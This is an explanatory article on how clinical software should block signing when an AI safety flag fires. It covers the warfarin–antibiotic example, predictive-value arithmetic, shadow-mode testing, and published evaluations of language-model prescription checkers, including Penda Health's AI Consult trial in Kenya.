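# Soft and hard blocks for AI safety flags in clinical software: when a clinician's acknowledgement is enough to proceed

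## Safety flags and the kinds of block between a draft and a signature

A safety flag is a software warning that a draft document or order may cause serious harm to a patient. Safety flags are a form of clinical decision support, a group of tools that show clinicians information inside the electronic health record while they make decisions. For the past twenty years, most flags have been rule-based alerts, which come from fixed rules or drug databases. More recently, developers have started using AI models, which can read a whole note, prescription or discharge summary and flag a problem before the clinician signs.

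For any safety flag, someone has to decide on the block, which is what the clinician must do before signing. It might be a single click, or the sign button might stay disabled until a pharmacist agrees or the prescription changes. A heavy block can delay treatment the patient needs, but a light one lets the clinician sign a dangerous prescription after a second's attention.

### How a draft becomes final

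*Resource Composition*, part of a health-record data standard from the standards organisation HL7, lists four statuses for a clinical document: preliminary, final, amended and entered-in-error. A preliminary document may be incomplete or unverified. It becomes final once an appropriate person has verified it and nobody plans further work on it. The status generally moves in only one direction, so a clinician who finds a mistake in a final document has to issue a new version. This doesn't change copies already sent out, so a family doctor who received the faulty summary will still have it, even if the correction also arrives.

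The same standard provides for recording who attested to the document's accuracy, when, and in what capacity. In American hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the responsible person to authenticate every entry in the medical record, with a date and time. Sign-off makes a document or order final and sends it on, and it is also a personal commitment by the signer. It is the last point at which an error can be fixed simply by editing the draft.

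### Where a check can run

The simplest checks run when the clinician leaves a field, for instance to catch a dose in impossible units. Checks that need more of the record usually run at a few set moments. An HL7 standard called CDS Hooks lets the record system call an outside program at these moments. According to MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, the record system announces the event, the program requests and processes the patient's data, and the record system displays any advice the program returns.

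Opening the patient's record is one such moment, and choosing a drug is another. Under HL7's *order-select* (2023), a check can run as soon as the clinician selects an order and again each time they pick a detail of it, though the dose may be only a default at first. Under HL7's *Order Sign*, the check runs when the clinician is ready to sign, with the dose, quantity and route filled in and the order still a draft. Some hospitals run the check later. *Impact of a "Chart Closure" Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* (2021) evaluated an alert tied to closing the chart, meant to get more patients with diabetes and high blood pressure onto recommended drugs.

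If a safety flag appears early, the clinician can easily change course, but the software has little information to work with. At signing, the software has all the information, but the clinician has already decided on a plan and explained it, and the patient may be ready to leave.

### The warfarin case

In an invented example, a hospital has treated a 76-year-old man for a urinary infection. He takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. A junior doctor drafts a discharge summary that sends him home with a course of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The draft includes no plan for a blood test.

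Warfarin slows clotting, and the margin between too little and too much is narrow. Clinicians track its effect with a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR); a higher number means slower clotting. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which the antibiotic probably raises the INR. It inhibits the liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it kills gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, which the body needs to make clotting factors.

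The studies in their review are observational, and the illnesses that antibiotics treat might themselves cause bleeding. One comparison partly addresses this problem. Among older warfarin users with urinary infections, the odds of a bleed in the upper gut were 2.8 times as high with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as with amoxicillin or ampicillin (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 5.32). In another study, the odds ratio for hospitalisation with gut bleeding was 1.46 in the first five days after the prescription, 2.54 in days six to ten and 2.04 in days eleven to fifteen, then fell to a level that could not be distinguished from no effect. So the risk peaks after our patient has gone home, where there is no ward nurse to notice a bleed.

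Still, nothing forbids the combination. Vega and colleagues advise close monitoring, and a lower warfarin dose where a patient needs both drugs. A careful doctor could sign this prescription on purpose, with a blood test booked for the third day. A careless one could sign the identical prescription without having noticed the warfarin. (The pair also has a place in the history of blocks, since a randomised trial tested a nearly hard one on it.)

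### Five levels of block

Suppose that the software flags the summary at sign-off. The designer has five broad options.

| Level | What the doctor must do to sign | On the warfarin case | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | A line beside the antibiotic names the interaction; the sign button works as usual | No block |
| Acknowledgement | Confirm having seen the flag | A box covers the summary until the doctor clicks "Seen" | Soft |
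| Justification | Choose or type a reason, which the system stores | The doctor enters "INR on day three, warfarin reduced" | Soft |
| Release | Obtain permission from a second person | A pharmacist reads the draft and either unlocks it or phones the doctor | Hard |
| No way through | Change the document | The sign button stays off until the doctor changes the antibiotic or adds a safeguard that the designer has agreed to accept | Hard |

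A block is soft if one clinician, alone and with their own login, can get the document signed as it stands, no matter how many fields they must fill in to justify it. It is hard if signing requires another person's release or a change to the document.

Some designs are harder to classify. A screen may instruct the doctor to call the pharmacy and then offer a button marked "I have called". By the test above this is a soft block, even though the instruction sounds like a hard one, because the software cannot check whether anyone called and a doctor in a hurry can press the button anyway. It becomes a hard block only if the pharmacist has to unlock it.

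How well the heaviest block works depends largely on which changes clear the flag. A doctor who must drop trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole will choose another drug, which may also interact with warfarin. In a chart review by Vega and colleagues, warfarin patients with urinary infections had an average peak INR of 3.56 on ceftriaxone, another common antibiotic, compared with 2.3 on ciprofloxacin. Switching to ceftriaxone would satisfy a block that checks only for the original pair, but the patient might be no safer. A block that also accepts a booked blood test and a lower warfarin dose lets a careful doctor proceed without switching antibiotics.

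A flag's severity and the strength of its block are separate settings, though software has often merged them. *docs: issue 22*, a proposal from the CDS Hooks developer forum, argued against listing "hard-stop" among the standard's urgency levels, because the term describes what the user is allowed to do next. The proposal would move it to a separate field with four values, from no-stop to hard-stop. A designer could then mark the warfarin flag as severe and still let a clinician proceed by acknowledging it.

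### What "hard stop" means from one study to the next

"Hard stop" is the usual term for a hard block in the literature, but its definitions differ widely. Under the strictest, the developers' proposal, the user "has no choice but to accept a suggestion", so a block that a pharmacist can release would not count. Powers and colleagues, in a 2018 systematic review of hard-stop alerts, used a less strict definition, which required either outright prevention or an override by a third party. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, used a slightly looser one. They let the user continue after "significant required action", such as a call to a pharmacist or specialist, which leaves open whether the expert has to agree.

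The loosest definition of a hard stop comes from Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021), *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. They interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a state law that caps a first opioid prescription at five days for acute pain and seven after surgery. They classed an alert as a hard stop if the prescriber had to respond before moving on, and as a soft stop if the prescriber could close it without deciding anything. One prescriber described a screen that asked whether the prescription complied with the law and required a click on yes or no. Blackburn and colleagues counted this as a hard stop, but by the test used here it is an acknowledgement, which is the lightest kind of block.

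The administrators running these systems also switched between terms within an answer, and one described the same alert both as a block on longer prescriptions and as a warning to anyone who wanted to write one. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found the same inconsistency among 27 published studies. "Hard-stop" meant a click in one study and, in another, an actual block that could send the physician to the laboratory director. The review put the two in different categories, which seems right.

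These studies all concern rule-based alerts, but their inconsistent labels can also mislead anyone who applies the findings to AI flags. A hospital might read that hard stops changed prescribing with little delay and decide to require a pharmacist's release, when the study had tested a yes-or-no click. A click takes a few seconds at any hour, but a release at two in the morning has to wait until someone finds a pharmacist. Readers comparing two results need to check what each screen required clinicians to do, because the label may not make that clear.

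### Rule-based alerts and AI flags

A rule-based alert for the warfarin case is easy to write. It shows a warning when the coded medication list contains warfarin and the new order is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect it. But it fires even when the doctor has already arranged the blood test, unless someone wrote in that exception, and it does not fire when the only mention of warfarin is a sentence in the narrative about the anticoagulation clinic.

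A language model can read that sentence and notice the blood test too. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compares an AI method with a hospital's rule-based system on 100 real inpatient records. Of the rule-based system's flags, 52.1% were correct, and it caught 67.6% of the real problems. For the AI method, the figures were 74.3% and 70.3%. These percentages would fit a small sample of 37 real problems, of which the rule-based system caught 25 with 48 flags and the AI method caught 26 with 35 flags. If those counts are right, the AI method's gain came almost entirely from raising 14 fewer false alarms, since it caught only one more real problem.

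AI systems also make mistakes when weighing context. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-weight OpenAI model on the coded records of 277 English patients, without free text, and had an expert clinician mark the results. The model flagged a problem in every patient who had one and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who had none. Yet it got all the issues and the proposed remedy right in only 46.9% of patients. Failures of contextual reasoning, such as applying a guideline without adjusting it to the person, outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. The factual errors came in coherent, plausible prose, so a hurried doctor may not notice when the model describes a drug interaction that doesn't exist.

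AI flags can also change from one run to the next. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on simulated clinical tasks, running each task five times with identical inputs. The models were writing orders, not flagging them. With the larger model at a fairly random setting, the set of orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. The study shows that this variation happens, but its rates don't carry over to the stronger models a hospital might buy.

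Turning the randomness down helps, but it may not make results fully reproducible. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their local set-up was exactly reproducible at the zero setting. Cloud services don't guarantee this, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes patients' identities from clinical notes. Requests may run on different hardware, small rounding differences enter the arithmetic, and one changed word early in a long output can alter everything after it. With a hard block, a doctor whose summary fails the check could therefore press "sign" again without changing the summary, and pass.

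### Override, alert fatigue and automation bias

An override is a decision to proceed without making the change recommended in the flag. It is appropriate if reviewers with access to the record judge the decision clinically right, as they probably would for the doctor who booked the blood test.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings because there are too many of them or too few that matter. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where inpatient staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or just under five seconds on each. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* quotes a range of 49% to 96% for the share of drug safety alerts that clinicians override. Both sets of figures describe ordinary alerts in the health record, not AI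 flags.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output, or on the absence of a warning, without checking. A junior doctor who knows that the software screens for interactions may stop looking for them. If warfarin then appears only in the narrative text and the software checks only the coded list, no flag appears and the summary goes out.

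## Measuring how often a flag is right before choosing a block

Every block takes up a clinician's time, but it helps the patient only if the flag is correct. Before choosing a block, the designer therefore needs to know the flag's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a pharmacist takes ten minutes to release each blocked document. If nine flags in ten are correct, nearly all of that time goes to patients in danger. If only one in ten is correct, the pharmacist spends an hour and a half on false alarms for each real problem, and nine patients wait unnecessarily.

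### How rare problems produce false flags

Positive predictive value depends on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of documents that contain a severe problem. Sensitivity is the share of those documents that the software flags. Specificity is the share of the other documents that it does not flag.

If a hospital checks 10,000 discharge summaries and 1% contain a severe problem, software with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 and misses 10. At 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 summaries, producing 495 false flags. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, or 15%. Raising the specificity to 99.5% reduces the false flags to about 50, so about 65% of all flags are correct.

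The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

With sensitivity fixed at 90%, it gives these shares of correct flags:

| Prevalence of severe problems | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

When problems are rare, sensitivity has little effect on these figures. Even if the software caught all 100 bad summaries, at 95% specificity only 17% of its flags would be correct. Specificity matters far more. If each release takes ten minutes, the 495 false flags take more than 80 hours of pharmacists' time, compared with about 8 hours at 99.5% specificity. If the doctor only has to click "Seen", at five seconds a click, the same 495 flags take about 40 minutes, although they also wear down the doctor's attention.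 A break-even formula can weigh the lost time and attention against the harm prevented, but it needs the share of correct flags as an input.

Benchmark results can mislead a buyer, as the top row of the table shows. One test set in *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that check medication safety, pairs 176 real hospital admissions with proposed drugs, and 240 of the 480 pairs are unsafe. A checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right in 95% of its flags on this set, but in only 15% of them at the imaginary hospital. The benchmark's documentation also warns that a model could get 100% on the score for naming the type of risk by flagging all 17 types for every patient, which would make it useless in a clinic.

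### What "correct" can mean

A reviewer who marks a flag as correct may mean that the stated fact is true, that the risk applies to this patient, or that the plan should change. In the warfarin case, the stated fact is true because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the INR. The risk applies if the patient will still be taking warfarin during the antibiotic course, but not if his doctor has just stopped it for good. If the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose and booked a blood test, the plan can stay as it is.

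AI flags can fail on each of these questions, and the English primary-care study by Normand and colleagues has an example of each. The model produced a false claim that a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, contained the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. It flagged a patient's two strengths of the blood-pressure drug ramipril as a duplication. She did have two prescriptions, but they added up to an intended dose that no single tablet provides, so there was no risk. The model also recommended restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman had come off nine months earlier. She did have heart disease, but the reviewing clinician thought the recommendation was wrong for someone in her condition.

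How often a flag is right can depend heavily on what counts as right. The model flagged 218 patients and named at least one real problem in 206 of them (94%). Its list of problems was fully right for 121 (56%), and it also proposed a suitable remedy for only 71 (33%). A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures as the share of correct flags. For a hard block that clears only when the doctor makes the recommended change, 33% seems the relevant figure, since a wrong remedy would either hold up the document or end up in it. A flag that requires only an acknowledgement can meet a lower standard, because the doctor can take the warning and ignore the advice.

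Rule-based alerts need the same scrutiny. The clinician in this study also reviewed patients flagged by simple prescribing rules, and agreed that someone should intervene in 7 of 10 cases of warfarin with an antibiotic, 9 of 9 cases of an anti-inflammatory painkiller in a patient with a peptic ulcer, and 5 of 10 cases of methotrexate without a liver test. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a hospital should measure each kind of flag separately.

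### 38,409 "very severe" alerts

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined two years of rule-based alerts at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. A group of physicians and pharmacists there had sorted drug interactions by severity. Interactions in the top category, "very severe", triggered what this report calls a soft block with a justification, an alert that a prescriber could pass only by typing a reason and confirming it with a password.

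The software raised 38,409 of these alerts, and prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists later reviewed the reasons for 14,320 overrides and judged that in 96.8% of them the interaction didn't matter or the override was justified. In the other 3.2%, or 453 cases, they sent the physician a recommendation, and physicians accepted about four-fifths of these.

The 3.2% leaves out the alerts that prescribers heeded, so it is not a positive predictive value. A rough estimate of that value is about 15%, assuming that every heeded alert was correct and that the unreviewed overrides were like those pharmacists reviewed. This happens to match the result for the imaginary hospital at 95% specificity, even though local experts had already cut the list of alerts down to the worst interactions.

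Nearly half of the alerts (49.8%) were for one pairing, a newer oral anticoagulant with another anticoagulant, usually an injected heparin. Taking both at once can cause serious bleeding, so the stated risk was real. But the software checked for the other drug within seven days before or after the prescription, so it also raised an alert when a doctor switched a patient from one drug to the other, which is normal. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides for this pairing and found that the patient's prescriptions overlapped in 88 of them (1.1%). Physicians accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

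Those 88 patients are a reason for some kind of block, since a doctor typed a reason and went ahead each time. But if every alert for this pairing had required a pharmacist's release, the pharmacy would have handled about 26 requests a day, nearly all for patients who were switching drugs. It would be better to correct the time window and measure again before considering a harder block.

Another 31.8% of alerts concerned pairs of drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat seen on an electrocardiogram. It was often unclear whether these alerts justified changing the plan. Many doctors explained that the patient's interval was normal or that they were already monitoring it, and pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.7% of the overrides they reviewed. The rate was higher for some rarer pairings, such as valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, with a carbapenem antibiotic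 (10 of 63). All of these alerts had the same severity label and block.

In a survey that about one in ten physicians answered, 56 named the anticoagulant pairing as the least useful alert and 53 named it as the most useful, so asking prescribers wouldn't have settled which alerts to keep.

### Language models that check prescriptions

Studies of AI flags are much smaller, and most use samples rich in errors. Ong, Jin and colleagues in Singapore adapted 91 prescribing errors from hospital reports and placed them in 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties (*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, 2025). They compared five models and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An answer counted only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed a suitable action and created no new risk. On its own, the model caught 51% of the errors, and 35% of the problems it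 raised were real. The cases averaged more than two errors each, so the 35% is probably higher than the same model would reach on a normal ward.

Six pharmacists then reviewed cases with and without the model's output. They caught 61% of the errors with the output and 46% without it, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). For dosing errors, they caught 43% with the output and 52% without it.

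The results in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) look far more favourable. The researchers ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital and gave it text from the drugs' package inserts. Two experienced pharmacists, who had not seen the model's output, judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The model flagged 77, including all 62, so about 80% of its flags were correct. Two junior pharmacists each reviewed one half of the prescriptions unaided and the other half with the model's flags. Together they found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions without the model and 61 with it, and they dismissed 10 of its 15 false flags.

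But 29% of these prescriptions had a problem. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 53% of the same model's flags would be right if 10% of prescriptions had a problem, and 35% if 5% did. For the imaginary hospital, where 1% of prescriptions have a problem, the formula gives about 9%.

The study also has little bearing on the warfarin case, because most of the errors were drugs that didn't fit the diagnosis and no prescription in the sample contained a clinically significant drug interaction. The model seems weak on interactions. Without the package inserts, it invented 16 of them. With the inserts, it still made a false statement about 10 prescriptions, and 8 of those statements were about interactions.

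In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. It reported 726, about seven per patient. UpToDate, a widely used reference database, put 80 of these (11%) in its two most severe categories and listed no interaction for 349. A database rating doesn't settle whether an interaction is dangerous for a particular patient, but a block on these flags would have stopped nearly every order.

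The paper's positive predictive value of 81.5% measures how well the model and the database agreed on "major" versus "contraindicated" among 84 patients with a severe interaction, rather than how often a flag was right. It leaves out the 17 patients whom GPT-5 flagged but for whom the database listed nothing severe. The patient counts also look doubtful, because the paper reports a median of zero database interactions per patient, which is impossible if 84 of the 101 had at least one. The count of individual alerts is probably more reliable.

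*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, which contained 270 known problems. Kimi K2 found 70% of them, DeepSeek's chat model 65%, Qwen3.5-Plus 57%, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 52% and GPT-4o mini 45%. The ranking changed with the type of problem. Qwen3.5-Plus was third overall but found the most drug interactions (73%), while DeepSeek found 39%. The answer key listed only real problems, so false flags didn't count against a model, and the results don't show what share of flags were correct.

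All of these models now have stronger successors, so the error rates are out of date. A newer model will probably do better, but these studies don't show by how much. A hospital therefore has to use its own documents to measure what share of the model's severe flags are correct.

### Running the system in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the flagging system runs on live documents and logs its output without showing it to clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this, including "silent trial" and "silent evaluation".

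Testing on old records is easier, but the results may not carry over to live use. *The silent trial* describes an AI model that predicted a kidney blockage in infants. It scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. For software that reads discharge summaries, a new template or a renamed medication field could cause a similar drop.

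Logging flags isn't enough to measure how often they are right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running these trials.

A trial of a sign-off check should run when the real flag would appear, on the same data, with the exact model and prompt that the hospital plans to use. Existing alerts should stay on. They already remove some errors, so the AI system will have fewer to find, and a smaller share of its flags will be both correct and new. The log should include the draft as it stood when the check ran, because the doctor may change it a minute later.

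The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens if someone reading the log finds a patient in danger. Clinicians can't act on a warning they never see, so a reviewer who reads the log within a day or so needs a way to call the ward.

Teams can use shadow results directly in design. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project in which the team used them to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case, the document in which a health organisation argues that a system is safe to use.

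### Reviewing flags and unflagged documents

A random sample of flags gives a direct estimate of the positive predictive value. With 100 flags, the margin of error is about nine percentage points if the true figure is 65%. Even 30 flags are enough to tell 15% from 65%. The hospital needs a sample of this size for each kind of flag that might get its own block, and collecting one may take months for rare kinds.

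Reviewers should first judge each document without knowing whether the software flagged it, because knowing could sway their judgement. In the study by Normand and colleagues, the clinician could see the model's answers and agreed with it on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients. From ten repeated runs on each patient, the researchers calculated that a fresh run of the model would match its original answers only about 88% of the time. The clinician's agreement was probably higher than this because the model's answers were visible during the review.

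Reviewers can't stay blinded throughout, because they have to read a flag to judge whether its stated fact is true. A workable order is to mix flagged and unflagged documents, have two reviewers independently record any severe problem, and let a third settle disagreements. The reviewers then see the flag and answer the three questions about it. This second look can also correct the reviewers' earlier judgements. In the Shanghai study, the experts looked again at prescriptions they had passed but someone or the model had flagged, and changed their minds about three.

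Reviewers can find what the software misses by checking unflagged documents, but a simple random sample of them reveals little. At the imaginary hospital, when the software has 95% specificity, 9,415 summaries have no flag and 10 of these contain a severe problem. A random sample of 200 would contain none of the 10 about four times in five. It is more efficient to oversample high-risk patients, such as those on warfarin or methotrexate, and then weight the results to match the hospital's real mix of patients.

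Normand and colleagues made this kind of calculation for patients whom the prescribing rules had not picked out. The model flagged 46.3% of them. The clinician confirmed a problem in 46 of 51 flagged patients and found none in 44 unflagged ones. Weighting the two groups by their real size gave a positive predictive value of 90%, a specificity of 92% and a sensitivity of 100%. The positive predictive value is so high partly because the clinician found some issue in about four patients in ten, and problems serious enough to justify a hard block would be much rarer. The sensitivity is uncertain because only 44 unflagged patients were checked. Dividing three by the sample size, a rule of thumb for samples with no misses, shows that about 7% of unflagged patients could still have a problem, which would lower the sensitivity to about 92%.

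### Repeated runs and fresh tests

Since AI flags can change between runs, the hospital should run each sampled document several times and count how often the verdict changes. The model in the NHS study repeated its verdict in 96.4% of further runs when it had flagged a patient, but in only 62.9% when it had not. Most of the instability was therefore in false flags.

The count should compare verdicts rather than wording. Ong and colleagues reported high reproducibility for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they measured how similar the texts were, and two nearly identical paragraphs can differ in the one word that decides whether a block appears. If verdicts change often, the designer could require a flag to appear in, say, three of five runs before it blocks anything. Requiring this would create a different checker, whose sensitivity and specificity would have to be measured separately.

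Any change of model or prompt, even a small edit to the prompt, calls for a fresh test. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but unsupported*, tested five models in June 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model about the liver risks of 47 drugs, three times with each of two prompts. One prompt had the model answer from memory. The other supplied research abstracts and told the model to decline if they held no direct evidence. For the 38 drugs without direct evidence, the models declined between 5% and 33% of the time from memory, and every time under the stricter prompt. The difference partly reflects how well the models follow instructions, since the stricter prompt told them to decline. When answering from memory, the models also gave confident low-risk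 ratings to some drugs known to injure the liver, and a safety check that relied on those ratings would not raise a flag.

A model can also change without the hospital's knowledge. Ceylan and colleagues used the same product name and settings throughout their study but could not confirm that the underlying model had stayed the same. A hospital can ask its vendor for a fixed version and for notice before any update. It can also keep a set of documents that its reviewers have already judged and run them through the system after every change. Scores on those documents will be too high if the developers have tuned the prompt on them, so a major change also needs a new period in shadow mode with documents not used for tuning.

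## What clinicians do with severe AI flags when acknowledgement is enough

The best direct evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a pop-up when it finds a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge the pop-up but can carry on without changing anything. Researchers studied this version of the tool twice in 2025, first in a quality-improvement study and then in a randomised trial.

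Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. After three years of study and a fourth under supervision, they can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

### From a button to a pop-up

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, so it couldn't catch mistakes they didn't suspect. They rated about a third of its responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up.

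Despite this approval, clinicians often didn't act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had pressed the button. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response.

In the same review, when clinicians' first notes contained a risk to the patient, they reduced or removed it after reading the advice in about 22% of visits. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes reflected that advice in 58% of them. These figures probably overstate how much more readily clinicians follow harmful advice, because most of the serious cases were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Some clinicians may therefore have been counted as following harmful advice when they had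 left their plan unchanged.

Penda's second version, from January 2025, runs in the background each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record and returns one of three colours. Green is a tick that means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge. This is the lightest kind of soft block, although it interrupts the visit rather than the final signature.

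Penda meant red flags to signal likely or severe harm, but they covered more than dangerous prescriptions. Penda also chose to have missing vital signs trigger a red flag. When the study began, 45% of visits got a red flag on the first check of at least one part of the record. Clinicians might respond differently in a hospital that reserves severe flags for rare dangers.

### Visits "left in red"

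*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the second version at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool, which left 57 with it and 49 without. The tool ran in shadow mode for those without it, so the researchers knew which flags they would have seen. The study reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting.

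Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. When a clinician changes the record after a red flag, the software checks it again, and the colour should turn yellow or green if the change fixed the problem. If the clinician acknowledges the flag without changing the record, the visit stays red.

At the start, the rate of problems left in place was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the flags and for those who didn't. Later it fell to about 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it.

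The rate doesn't show why a clinician left a flag standing. Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons: the clinician didn't see the flag, didn't read it, or read it and decided against the advice. Deciding against the advice would sometimes be appropriate. One clinician complained of getting red flags for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Leaving that visit in red was probably right. A low rate can also mislead, because a clinician might clear a flag by rewording the note without changing the care.

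Part of the fall to 20% happened before any flag appeared. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started red dropped from 45% to 35% over the study, while the share stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some of the problems.

A rough calculation separates the effect of this learning from the effect of clinicians responding to flags. By the end, about 35 in every 100 visits with the tool started red and 20 finished red, so clinicians cleared about 15 of the 35. Without the tool, about 47 started red and 40 finished red, so about 15% of the red visits cleared because the clinician went on to complete the record. If red visits with the tool had cleared at that lower rate, about 30 in 100 would have finished red instead of 20. So about half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from fewer visits starting red, and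 the other half came from clinicians responding to the flags.

These figures are approximate, partly because a visit can start green and turn red later. Still, they suggest that more than half of the visits that started red ended red, even when the tool performed best.

### Coaching and peer comparison

During the first month, Penda's reviewers found most of the red flags sound, so they were concerned that clinicians so often left them unresolved. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red flags because they didn't know how important the flags were.

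From March, Penda worked directly on how clinicians responded to the flags. Branch managers and a respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people one to one. In training sessions, clinical leaders reviewed real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red flag. Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of clinicians they ranked in. Many were surprised by how they compared. Those who did well received public recognition.

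The left-in-red rate halved after this, but coaching may not explain the whole drop. Penda had also been rewriting the prompt to remove unhelpful flags, and fixing delays and display faults that kept some flags from reaching clinicians in time. The study had no group that got the fixes without the coaching.

Some clinicians hardly responded to the flags. The 10th percentile for the share of severe flags a clinician left unresolved fell from 20% to zero, and the middle of the range also improved considerably, but the 90th percentile worsened again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians in the worst tenth may have been generally disengaged, but they might also have had harder cases or good reasons to disagree. The worst tenth of the 57 clinicians in the group is about six people, so a manager could go through the unresolved flags with each of them. This would be more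 informative than another round of general training.

### Errors, final colours and longer visits

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March on, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In the first month, when they were leaving most red flags unresolved, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

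The later reduction amounts to one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. This implies that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with about 49% with it. Either the raters applied a demanding standard, or the clinics had a lot of room for improvement, or both.

Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the colour of the tool's final check, including the checks that ran in shadow mode. This table gives the share of records with an error:

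| Part of the record | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For treatment, a record that stayed red was about twice as likely to contain an error as one that finished green. But physicians found no meaningful error in about a third of the red records, so a clinician who acknowledged the flag and kept the plan was sometimes right. About a third of the green records did contain an error, so treating the green tick as approval is risky. For tests, the colour was not a useful guide to whether the record contained an error.

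The physicians often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a treatment plan contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the mismatch between colours and errors may come from their ratings.

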